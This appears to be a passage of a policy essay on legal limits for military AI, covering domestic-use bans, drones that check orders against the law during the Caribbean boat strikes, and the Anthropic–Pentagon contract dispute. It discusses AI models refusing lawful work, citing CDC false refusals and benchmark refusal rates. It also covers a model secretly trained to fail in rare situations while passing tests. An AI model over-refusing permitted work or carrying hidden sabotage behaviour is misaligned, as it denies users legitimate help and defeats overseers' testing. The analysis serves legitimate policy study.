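The unit still has to find the six enemy soldiers acting as saboteurs. Suppose the city has 100,000 adults, and the software recognizes all six saboteurs but also wrongly flags one resident in a thousand. It would flag 106 people, 100 of them innocent. A fully obedient system with the same cameras would do no better unless its commander was willing to have all 106 shot.

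It would be more practical to have the unit guard the substations and stop anyone who cuts through a fence, whatever his nationality. The domestic-use limit wouldn't interfere with that, but it would weaken the defense in the rest of the city, because the unit couldn't run checkpoints or enforce a curfew, and either might catch the saboteurs earlier. Police or human soldiers with proper authority would have to do that work. The unit could pass them information, since courts have generally not counted such passive help as executing the laws, although its cameras would then raise the same questions about watching Americans as Section 702 does.

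### Cases where the limit could help an enemy

An open invasion is the easiest of the hard cases. Tanks, warships and cruise missiles are recognizably military, so a unit can fight them at home under the same rules as abroad. The people around them present a harder problem. In an 1866 case that Breyer quotes, the Supreme Court allowed military rule only where war was actually under way and the courts could not operate. A designer could copy this rule by relaxing the limit in a marked combat zone and keeping it elsewhere. The map of that zone would have to be updated as the front moved, as in Ukraine.

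Foreign-backed insurgency is a harder case because many of the fighters would be citizens. A foreign government might supply money, weapons and a few advisers while local people planted the bombs. The Ninth Circuit's definition of rebellion fits this badly because a secret campaign isn't "open and avowed". The Insurrection Act has broader terms, such as "conspiracy" and "unlawful combination", so a president could probably use it instead. Until the president did, an AI unit bound by the court's definition would leave the insurgents to the police. A state without this limit could attack them at once, and would sometimes gain by it. But it would also kill more people by mistake, which can bring an insurgency new recruits.

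On computer networks, an attack's apparent location is a poor guide to its origin. An attacker abroad might reach an American water company through a citizen's hacked home router, so the hostile traffic would come from the citizen's equipment. A rule against acting on anything that belongs to a citizen would block the defense, perhaps when there were only seconds to respond. A rule based on the type of action works better. A military AI could block the traffic at the water company's own network, with the company's consent, and leave the router alone. Entering the router to delete the attacker's software is more intrusive and could require a judge's approval, which might cover thousands of infected routers at once. These checks would still hamper defense when a company hadn't agreed in advance, or when nobody could stop the attack without touching citizens' machines.

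An enemy who knows the rule can also exploit it. Enemy soldiers could dress as protesters and march on a base inside a real crowd, expecting the drones to hold their fire. People find such distinctions hard too. During the Los Angeles trial, the general who commanded the troops and a local immigration enforcement chief, himself a veteran, looked at photographs of raids. Neither could tell whether several of the people on their own side were soldiers or federal agents.

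This trick also works abroad against any army that tries to spare civilians, so the domestic limit accounts only for the extra hesitation at home. A designer can reduce that hesitation by letting the unit respond to what people do. Someone who fires a rocket at the base loses his protection, but the people next to him don't. The enemy still gets to shoot first, though, and a first shot at parked aircraft or a command post could do severe damage.

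Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result in the U.S. Supreme Court's Chicago case, gave an example of how limiting the president's use of the National Guard could do harm even with no foreign enemy involved. In his example, a mob is about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, the police are outnumbered, and the regular military can't get there in time. He wrote that under the majority's reading, the president presumably couldn't federalize the Guard under the provision Trump had used. Kavanaugh added that presidents might respond by using the regular military more. If so, a limit on the Guard could draw soldiers away from their foreign duties.

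### Who opens the exception

Supporters of the limit can answer most of these cases by letting a court or legislature lift it. If the country really is under attack, judges and legislators would probably agree quickly.

| Who can lift the ban | Delay | What a dishonest leader gains |
|---|---|---|
| The president alone | Minutes | Use of the force until someone stops him |
| The president for 72 hours, then a court or legislature | Minutes | Three days |
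| A court or legislature first | Hours or days | Nothing, unless it agrees |

Ordinary litigation would be too slow to stop saboteurs. The Chicago judge acted five days after the call-up, which is quick for a lawsuit. A judge on call could rule within hours, but an enemy might kill her or cut off her communications. A 72-hour rule avoids the delay, but three days may be enough for a coup, since Forethought observes that past plotters have succeeded with a few battalions.

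The more serious objection is that a leader can call his opponents invaders or terrorists. The Los Angeles case is a fairly close example, since the administration claimed a rebellion and the final appeals ruling came more than sixteen months later. Breyer also warned, as Kimmel had in 1878, that a president could use federal agents to stir up unrest and then cite it to justify sending troops. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Homeland Security News Wire's *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act* argued that Trump might use the act to send forces to polling places. Just Security reported that the Chicago ruling did not rule out his using the act or claiming inherent power, but that the court's reasoning created new obstacles to both.

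An invasion exception is harder to abuse if it depends on things a sensor can observe. It might cover military vehicles, aircraft, ships and anyone firing a weapon at the unit, but still ban crowd control unless a judge approved it. Drones would then not attack a protest march just because a president called it an invasion. Defeating a foreign army rarely requires dispersing a crowd, so the state would give up little in an ordinary war. It would give up more against foreign fighters who hid among civilians and had not yet fired. A broader exception would let the military act against them sooner, but it would have to rely on someone's word that they were foreign fighters.

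## Strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the test of a lawful order

On 2 September 2025, the US military destroyed a speedboat from Venezuela in the Caribbean and killed eleven people. President Trump called such crews narcoterrorists and said the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. An AI system that checked orders against the law would have had to decide whether he was right. If it had refused to carry out the strike, it would have stopped an attack on foreigners that the commander in chief had ordered.

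### Seventy-three strikes

The Intercept (2025) counted 20 attacks and at least 80 deaths by mid-November 2025. The military had disclosed 73 attacks in total by the end of November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026), so the pace fell from about two a week to about one. The Associated Press reports at least 246 deaths, and the news agency UPI at least 249.

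After a strike, Southern Command, the US military headquarters for Latin America, usually posts a video and says that intelligence confirmed the boat was trafficking. It rarely offers more evidence. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Ecuadorian fishermen who say that two armed drones from an American vessel hit their boat in March 2026 and severely burned two of the 17 crew. Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat hours earlier and found no contraband.

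The most disputed attack is the second strike on the first boat. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* cites a source who said that two people survived the initial strike and were trying to climb back onto the boat when the military hit it again. The White House said that Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, ordered the second strike. The Pentagon and several Republicans in Congress insist that the survivors may still have been in the fight.

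In notices to Congress, the administration called the cartels "non-state armed groups" and their smugglers "unlawful combatants". It described drug trafficking as an armed attack on the United States, which would make the strikes self-defense. The details are in a secret opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the Justice Department that interprets the law for the executive branch. The opinion reportedly also holds that the people who carried out the strikes can't be prosecuted.

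A later OLC memo, written to justify the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, gives part of the reasoning for the strikes. It states that the law of war permits killing civilians who take part in hostilities by "assisting in war-sustaining activities", which apparently include carrying drugs. Just Security objects that the memo cites no authority for this. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, offered a different argument for the strikes, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*) that traffickers intend harm because they want to create addicts.

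Critics deny that there is an armed conflict. Such a conflict requires an organized armed group with the structure and discipline of regular forces, and the cartels don't qualify, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Rights Groups Sue Trump Administration for Legal Justification of Deadly Boat Strikes*. Without a conflict, ordinary human rights law applies. The government must try to arrest smugglers and may kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life, as the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* explains. Other critics argue that the crews would not be lawful targets even under the law of war. Ben Saul, a United Nations human rights expert, said the attacks plausibly amount to crimes against humanity.

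The critics' argument is stronger. Selling a harmful product to willing buyers is a serious crime, but it is far from what people normally mean by an armed attack. The government has also kept its main defense secret, so outsiders can't check whether it has a better answer.

### Who may order force, and against whom

The dispute mixes the question of whether the president may order such force without Congress with the question of whether anyone may order it against these people. A vote in Congress could settle the first question under American law, but it wouldn't make smugglers combatants.

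The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has long held that the president may use force without congressional approval if it serves an important national interest and the expected fighting is too limited to count as a "war". Many scholars think this gives the president far too much discretion.

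Congress tried to set a clearer limit in the War Powers Resolution of 1973. A president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorizes it or extends the deadline, although he can take up to 30 more days to withdraw troops safely. Trump reported the first boat strike on 4 September 2025, so the 60 days ran out on 3 November, and at least 53 of the 73 strikes came after that date.

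The administration told lawmakers that the deadline didn't apply because the strikes were not "hostilities". It argued that the military was using mostly drones and that the boats were too far away to endanger Americans. President Obama's administration had made a similar argument about Libya in 2011. On this reading, a president could fight indefinitely with unmanned weapons without the deadline ever applying. To justify the killings, the government has also had to maintain that the campaign is an armed conflict, even though it says the strikes are not hostilities.

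The War Powers Resolution in effect requires two approvals, the second from Congress. It is an authorization check rather than a conduct limit, because it doesn't restrict which boats the military may hit or how. But an AI system that enforced it would have stopped the campaign in November 2025.

The boat strikes are a problem for the claim that authorization checks do not weaken a state against foreign adversaries, because that claim assumes everyone knows who is entitled to give an order. A system that required Congress's approval for the strikes would have blocked dozens of valid orders, unless that approval was legally necessary, in which case it would have blocked only orders the president had no right to give alone.

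Automatic enforcement would also change what happens when Congress does nothing. In October 2025, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to stop the strikes. Even if both houses had passed it, the president could have vetoed it, and Congress would have needed a two-thirds majority in each house to override him. If a machine enforced the 60-day deadline, the president would need Congress to pass an authorization, and a bare majority in one house could end a war by refusing. That may be what lawmakers intended in 1973, but it isn't how the country has fought wars since. A foreign enemy could also plan to hold out until the deadline.

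### AI agents that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest proposal for machines that check the law. It covers AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, which could include steering a military drone. A law-following agent is loyal to the person it works for but refuses to break the law for him. The alternative is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when its master would lose more from getting caught than he would gain from the crime.

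Such an agent would find the laws that bear on a task, reason about them in ordinary language, and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. Engineers would not write each law into it as code. The agent need not obey every law equally strictly. The core of criminal and constitutional law matters most, and the agent might sometimes be allowed to take an action it thinks may be illegal.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to prove that its AI agents follow the law before deploying them in sensitive jobs, because officials who break the law today face prison or lawsuits, whereas an AI agent does not. In one of their scenarios, a president who is losing an election orders a team of military cyber agents to assassinate her opponent. They acknowledge that foreign competitors may adopt AI without such concerns, and that slow adoption could weaken the state. They reply that a government can choose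 which laws bind its agents, so it doesn't have to choose between lawless AI and no AI.

They are less sure about disputed law. An agent relying on its own reading of the law might reach a highly unorthodox conclusion and act on it. Predicting what a court would decide is safer, provided the agent ignores the chance of a bribe, hidden evidence or a pardon. But courts almost never rule on some of the rules that bind the executive. For example, judges have generally dismissed lawmakers' suits over the War Powers Resolution, including one about Kosovo in 2000.

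The article also leaves open whether an executive agency's AI could lawfully reject the president's interpretation of the law. This is the main issue in the boat strikes, because the president's lawyers have approved them. A follow-up by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, adds that designers would have to choose a method of legal interpretation, such as following a statute's literal words or following its purpose. That choice could determine how the agent interprets the word "hostilities", and therefore whether the drones fly.

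### Three settings

Suppose an AI system controls the armed drones over the Caribbean, and its designers can choose how readily it refuses.

| When it refuses | First strike | Strike on the survivors | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the order is unlawful on any reasonable reading | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Only if the order is manifestly unlawful | Probably fires | Refuses, unless it accepts that they were still fighting | Continues |
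| Only if the executive's lawyers say it is unlawful | Fires | Fires if they approve | Continues |

The first setting would have prevented every strike, including any on boats that weren't carrying drugs. The United States would have lost little militarily, because the Coast Guard could still have stopped many of the boats. Fentanyl, which causes many American overdose deaths, typically arrives over land from Mexico anyway.

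The same setting could be disastrous in a larger war. If China invaded Taiwan, the president might want to sink the landing ships within hours. A reasonable lawyer could argue that he needed Congress's approval first, since nobody had yet attacked the United States, so the AI would refuse to fire while the troops came ashore. It would also have refused to take part in the bombing of Libya. Under this rule, any serious legal objection is enough to make the AI refuse, and nearly every use of force since 1945 has attracted at least one.

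Even a check this strict can fail if it is given false facts. If someone enters a false report that a fishing crew has just fired on an American ship, the AI will treat returning fire as lawful. Establishing the facts is often harder than applying the law, because a system that can interpret a statute still can't tell from the air whether a boat is carrying fish or cocaine.

The second setting weakens a state much less against foreign adversaries, since a state rarely needs a manifestly unlawful order to win a war. It would stop the assassination in O'Keefe and colleagues' scenario and probably the second strike on the first boat. The Pentagon's law of war manual uses firing on shipwrecked people as its example of a clearly illegal order. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* argues that the justification for hitting the survivors fails even if there was an armed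 conflict.

The Pentagon could answer that the two survivors weren't shipwrecked in the legal sense, because they were still fighting. The AI would then need a rule for deciding whether they were. If it relies on the commander's word, he can pass the check just by saying they are fighting. If it relies on its camera, it might refuse to fire on a man who is reaching for a rifle the camera doesn't show. A sensible compromise is to require some visible sign of fighting before attacking anyone in the water. The military would lose little by following that rule in this case, since the survivors were on a wrecked boat and could have been picked up.

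This setting would probably have let the rest of the campaign through. Critics think the campaign is obviously illegal, but the government's lawyers and some outside experts disagree, and an AI trained on legal writing would encounter both views. A government can also make an order look less clearly illegal by publishing legal opinions that defend it. The designers could make the system ignore opinions that the executive wrote to justify the operation in question, but the executive would have to accept that design.

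Under the third setting, the AI accepts whatever the executive's lawyers decide. Agencies generally treat OLC opinions as binding, so this is close to how the government works now. Apart from the time it takes to get an opinion, this setting barely hinders action against a foreign enemy. The AI can still stop a rogue admiral who has no legal opinion supporting his orders.

If an AI accepts government lawyers' approval as proof that an order is lawful, it checks only whether the right office has signed. That turns the legality check into an authorization check that gives hardly any protection against a president, who appoints the lawyers and can replace them. An analyst at the Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, told CNN that by the logic of the legal opinion on the boat strikes, the administration could use lethal force against any group that traffics drugs into the country, KION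 reported.

### What soldiers are supposed to do

American soldiers work under something like the second setting. Military law presumes that an order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it does so at his own risk. The presumption doesn't cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. Obeying an order is a defense unless the soldier knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

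Lieutenant William Calley tried this defense after the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. A court-martial convicted him anyway. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who saw the killing, landed to protect some of the villagers and told his crew to shoot any Americans who fired on them.

Under this standard, obeying is much safer for soldiers than refusing in a wide range of cases. The OLC opinion widens that range, because an ordinary sailor can hardly be expected to know the law better than the Justice Department. Human crews and commanders carried out all 73 boat strikes under this standard, so it did little to stop them. Some objections may have been less open. Admiral Alvin Holsey, the head of Southern Command, announced in October 2025 that he would retire early, reportedly after raising concerns about the strikes.

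On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. They did not specify any order. Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death". The Pentagon opened an investigation into one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, who as a retired Navy captain is still subject to military law. In January 2026, Hegseth censured him and began proceedings to reduce his retirement rank, which would cut his pension.

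Prosecutors sought criminal charges against the lawmakers, but a grand jury in Washington refused to indict them in February 2026. Two days later, Judge Richard Leon blocked the action against Senator Kelly because it probably violated his right to free speech. The ruling, which the government appealed, didn't give sailors the right to refuse a boat strike.

The video did little more than restate existing military law. An administration that reacts this way to a reminder of the duty to refuse unlawful orders is unlikely to buy drones that enforce that duty, unless Congress makes enforcement a condition of funding them.

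### A drone that says no

One argument for machines that refuse orders is that the other remedies are weak. Officials are immune from many lawsuits, presidents can issue pardons, and courts act long after people are dead. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether the boat strikes followed the military's targeting procedure, but not whether they were legal. Of these remedies, only a refusal before launch would have helped the two survivors.

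Refusing unlawful orders can also help a state abroad. In the autumn of 2025, Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats because it didn't want to be complicit in the strikes. Secretary of State Rubio promised in September 2026 to seek regional allies' approval for future attacks, calling cooperation "the most effective way to do it". A military that obeys every order may be less effective if partners withhold information or bases from a country they believe is breaking the law.

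Commanders still have a good reason to object, because they must know what their forces will do. An AI's legal judgment is harder to predict than a signature check, and a software update could change it just before an attack.

Identical machines also refuse all at once. If each of 100 pilots has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing an order, about 95 will fly. If 100 drones run the same model, and it has a 5 percent chance of refusing, all of them will usually fly, but one time in twenty none will. The average number of refusals is the same, but a commander can work around losing five aircraft more easily than losing all 100. O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar danger in the courts, where a single judge's ruling might change the behavior of every government agent overnight. They suggest sending such disputes to randomly chosen panels of judges.

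An enemy would also look for ways to trigger refusals. It could paint red crosses on ammunition trucks, or plant false documents suggesting that a headquarters is a school. Human pilots face the same tricks, but a pilot who suspects one can ask a colleague or take the risk himself. An enemy that finds a trick that works on one AI drone can use it against the whole fleet.

A weaker design would have the machine advise instead of refuse. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a drone in Thompson's position over My Lai. As a "coach", it could warn the soldiers that they were shooting civilians and perhaps report them to a higher headquarters. As an "enforcer", it could threaten to shoot. A coach leaves control with the commander, who can ignore its warnings. Reporting to a higher headquarters might have worked against Calley, but it would have been less useful on 2 September, when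 the admiral in command gave the order.

Checking earlier can solve more of the commanders' problem. Staff could submit a planned operation to the legality check days ahead, as they already do with human lawyers, and learn whether the machine would take part. They would then have time to answer its objections, change the plan, or ask Congress for authority. Once the drones were in the air, the machine could refuse only on a short published list of grounds, such as an order to kill people who are shipwrecked, wounded or surrendering. Commanders could train with that list and plan around it.

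The early review would still need one of the three settings, and a surprise attack might leave no time for it. In that case, the drones could launch with only the short list in force. They could help defend Taiwan on the first morning and would still refuse to fire on survivors in the water. But they would also take part in an illegal war if the president called it an emergency.

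## Anthropic's contract limits and the US Department of War

The company that sells an AI system can also limit how a state uses it. Anthropic, an American company, let the US military use its AI model Claude for many purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the Department excluded it as a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other. The evidence from those cases doesn't show that either of Anthropic's limits stopped or delayed any operation.

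### The two bans

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the terms. The Department had fewer restrictions than Anthropic's ordinary customers and could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two bans had been in the Department's terms from the start. The Department still gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

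The ban on mass surveillance of Americans limits domestic use, so it doesn't stop the Department from using Claude to read a foreign army's messages. It might hinder the search for foreign agents living among Americans, or the use of Americans' messages to foreigners, which intelligence agencies collect under Section 702. But because it covers only mass surveillance, it seems to allow the investigation of a particular suspect.

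The ban on lethal autonomous warfare is a conduct limit. Even a general authorized to attack a foreign tank column couldn't have Claude pick the tanks and fire on them without a human. How much the ban hurts the military depends on how well Claude could do the job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Department that Claude couldn't do it reliably. Claude also runs in data centers, so a drone with a jammed link couldn't use it. The ban matters more for software at a headquarters that might assign targets to many weapons at once.

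Neither ban depends on who gave the order, so a colonel who had seized a headquarters could have used Claude for anything the contract allowed. Apart from a disputed offer to grant exceptions by telephone, the dispute is therefore poor evidence on how much authorization checks weaken a state against foreign adversaries.

### "All lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025, the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans. From December to March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering.

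Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the Department's contracts for AI services. In the same section, he promised "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". He later wrote that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do.

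In a long essay published the same month, Amodei called on democracies to draw a "hard line" against their own abuses of AI, with firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He raised more practical concerns in his emails to Michael, writing that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also wrote that he was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running its operations.

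Amodei's practical and political arguments lead to different policies. If Claude is too unreliable to control weapons, the ban should end once it passes suitable tests. But if the danger is that a government will use AI to oppress its own people, a more reliable model makes it worse.

The "all lawful uses" clause excludes crimes but gives no protection beyond existing law. The executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, as they did for the boat strikes. Much of what worried Amodei is already legal. Agencies can buy Americans' personal data from brokers, and Pentagon policy allows autonomous weapons.

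At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would exclude it as a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the bans. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs.

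Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred any company that does business with the military from doing business with Anthropic.

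Anthropic had no practical way to veto an operation. Lin found that the bans were purely contractual. Once the Department had installed a model, Anthropic couldn't see its prompts, change it or shut it down. If a commander broke the terms, the company might never find out. SpaceX's power over Ukraine was far greater, because it could cut off a service that Ukrainian forces were using.

The lack of enforcement also weakened the protection for Americans. An official who wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance only had to break a contract, and Anthropic wouldn't have seen the violation.

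### The evidence of operational cost

Michael set out the Department's case in a four-page memo on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He added two declarations after Anthropic sued. They contain four main complaints.

The best-documented complaint concerns the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, where Claude refused some staff requests in 2025. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, which has safeguards that can block a request. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

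These look like false refusals, and they must have wasted some of the CDC staff's time. But they were unrelated to the two bans, since the health researchers' work involved neither spying on Americans nor firing weapons. The main lesson is that agencies should buy a version suited to their work. Lin's order describes no refusal by Claude Gov, though Claude Gov may retain some of the commercial version's safety training.

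Published tests give only a rough idea of how often a general model would refuse a legitimate military request. The highest refusal rate in *ARMOR 2025* was 1.7%, which would mean 17 refusals a year for a staff that sent a model a thousand requests. The rate might be much higher for requests to plan an attack than for that test's questions about military rules, or lower for a version of the model built for the military. The Department's logs would be better evidence than any public test, but nothing in Lin's account of the record suggests that the Department offered them.

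Michael's second complaint to the court was that Anthropic's leaders had said, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Such a call would inconvenience officers planning a strike and would be too slow to help a crew facing an incoming drone. An exception for air defense, agreed by both sides in advance much like pre-launch authorization, would have made the call unnecessary.

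Letting Anthropic lift the weapons ban by telephone would also have turned the ban from a conduct limit into an authorization check. A valid order would have needed a company executive's approval, which would have put a private citizen in the chain of command, and an enemy could have blocked the order by cutting the line. This need for approval is the strongest support for Michael's claim that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Still, the offer would have loosened the contract, which otherwise allowed no exceptions to the ban.

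In Lin's account, the only evidence for the offer is Michael's own declaration, which he signed almost four months after the meeting. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

The third complaint is about an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Maduro. An unnamed Anthropic executive apparently questioned the use of Claude in it while talking to one of the Department's software suppliers. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or the operation's legality or morality. Michael didn't cite anything Anthropic did to stop it, and he wrote that the contract clearly permitted the use. Amodei had told the Department before 27 February that Anthropic had no objection.

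The appeals court in Washington described the same incident as more serious. It cited evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Lin's account doesn't support that. If the press identified the operation correctly, the question didn't prevent it, since US forces captured Maduro. But a commander who hears that a supplier has doubts about one operation could reasonably wonder whether he can rely on that supplier for the next.

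The last complaint is about what Anthropic might do in the future. Michael first warned that it could disable Claude or change its behavior during a battle, and on 17 March he told the court that this was "reasonably likely". A week later he dropped the claim and wrote only about the risk from new versions. Anthropic had shown, without dispute, that an installed model doesn't change and that the company can't access it. Anthropic can change Claude's behavior only by training a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before use.

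The Department's remaining fear was that Anthropic might hide restrictions, which Lawfare called "undisclosed guardrails", in a later version of its model. Testing can't rule this out, because testers try the situations they expect, and a model trained to fail in one rare situation could pass every test. But the Department runs the same risk with any supplier, and a company that planned to sabotage its model would have little reason to announce its objections in the contract first. Government lawyers also said that the Department feared hidden changes regardless of what its contract allowed, so Anthropic wouldn't have removed the fear by accepting "all lawful uses".

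### Two rulings

The Department excluded Anthropic under two similar laws, and a different court ruled on each. Lin decided the California case on 27 August 2026. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

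| Question | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Department act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Could the Department have done something milder? | It never properly considered this | It could reasonably choose a clean break |

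Lin relied heavily on officials' behavior. They had praised Anthropic for two years while the bans were in force, and she found no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Lin concluded that officials would not have done these things if they believed Anthropic was a saboteur.

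Lin also held that the punishment went far beyond the stated concern. Trump's order covered agencies with no national security role, and the Department's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin set aside the designation but rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She wrote that the Department is free to choose another supplier.

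The law before the D.C. Circuit is broader, covering the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation even if the supplier means well, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive, but considered motive irrelevant under this law.

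MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the central finding that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

This conflicts with Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't enforce its terms technically, though both judges are partly right. Anthropic could not enforce its terms on a model it had already delivered, but it could train the next one to refuse. The CDC refusals show that Claude can turn down a government user's request. Nobody showed that Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to enforce either ban, or that it planned to.

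The majority had to decide only whether the Department's fear was reasonable, and it gave the government the benefit of the doubt because the case involved national security. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the bans harmed any operation. In April, the same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. They weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

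At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability and opacity are good reasons for caution about language models in weapons, but they apply equally to whatever replaces Claude. They also resemble Amodei's own argument for banning autonomous use.

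Henderson thought that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the other verbs in the law do. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The National Law Review adds that the government could now treat ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off customers who don't pay, as risks.

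Thayer (2026), who works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government, makes the best case for the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. This is a fair reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why the Department needed to call Anthropic a security risk. A piece in Lawfare argued that ordinary procurement law was enough to end the relationship.

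Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and defense contracts, but they don't let it punish companies for unrelated business with Anthropic. By mid-October the Pentagon still hadn't posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban widely, according to Steptoe.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because since 2018 it has reversed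 three major rulings that favored the executive.

### Losing the supplier

The Department ordered its offices to remove Claude from all their systems within 180 days. Staff had to find replacements, and contractors had to rebuild products that used Claude. Industry groups told Lin's court about canceled contracts and disrupted work. No published figure compares this disruption with the disruption from accepting the two bans.

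The Department's own statements make it hard to argue that the bans were a serious handicap. If it had many other suppliers, as Hegseth said, it could use Claude for intelligence analysis and another company's model for autonomous weapons, and the bans would add little more than some administration. If no other model was as good as Claude, excluding it weakened the Department more than the bans did, unless the Department urgently needed Claude for one of the two banned uses. Michael named no such need in his memo.

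The Department could answer that it was worried about precedent. If each of ten suppliers set its own limits, officers would have to remember which model they could use for what, and a mistake in battle could be deadly. That would be a real problem, though a single standard contract could remove most of it.

Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break on 27 February. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a note to his staff that The Information, a news site, later published. He was not a neutral judge, since his company had just lost the Pentagon's business. Still, the layer gives little protection against a government that wants to misuse the model unless it can block requests, in which case OpenAI has more power over a live operation than Anthropic ever had.

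### If Congress or a court had set the limits

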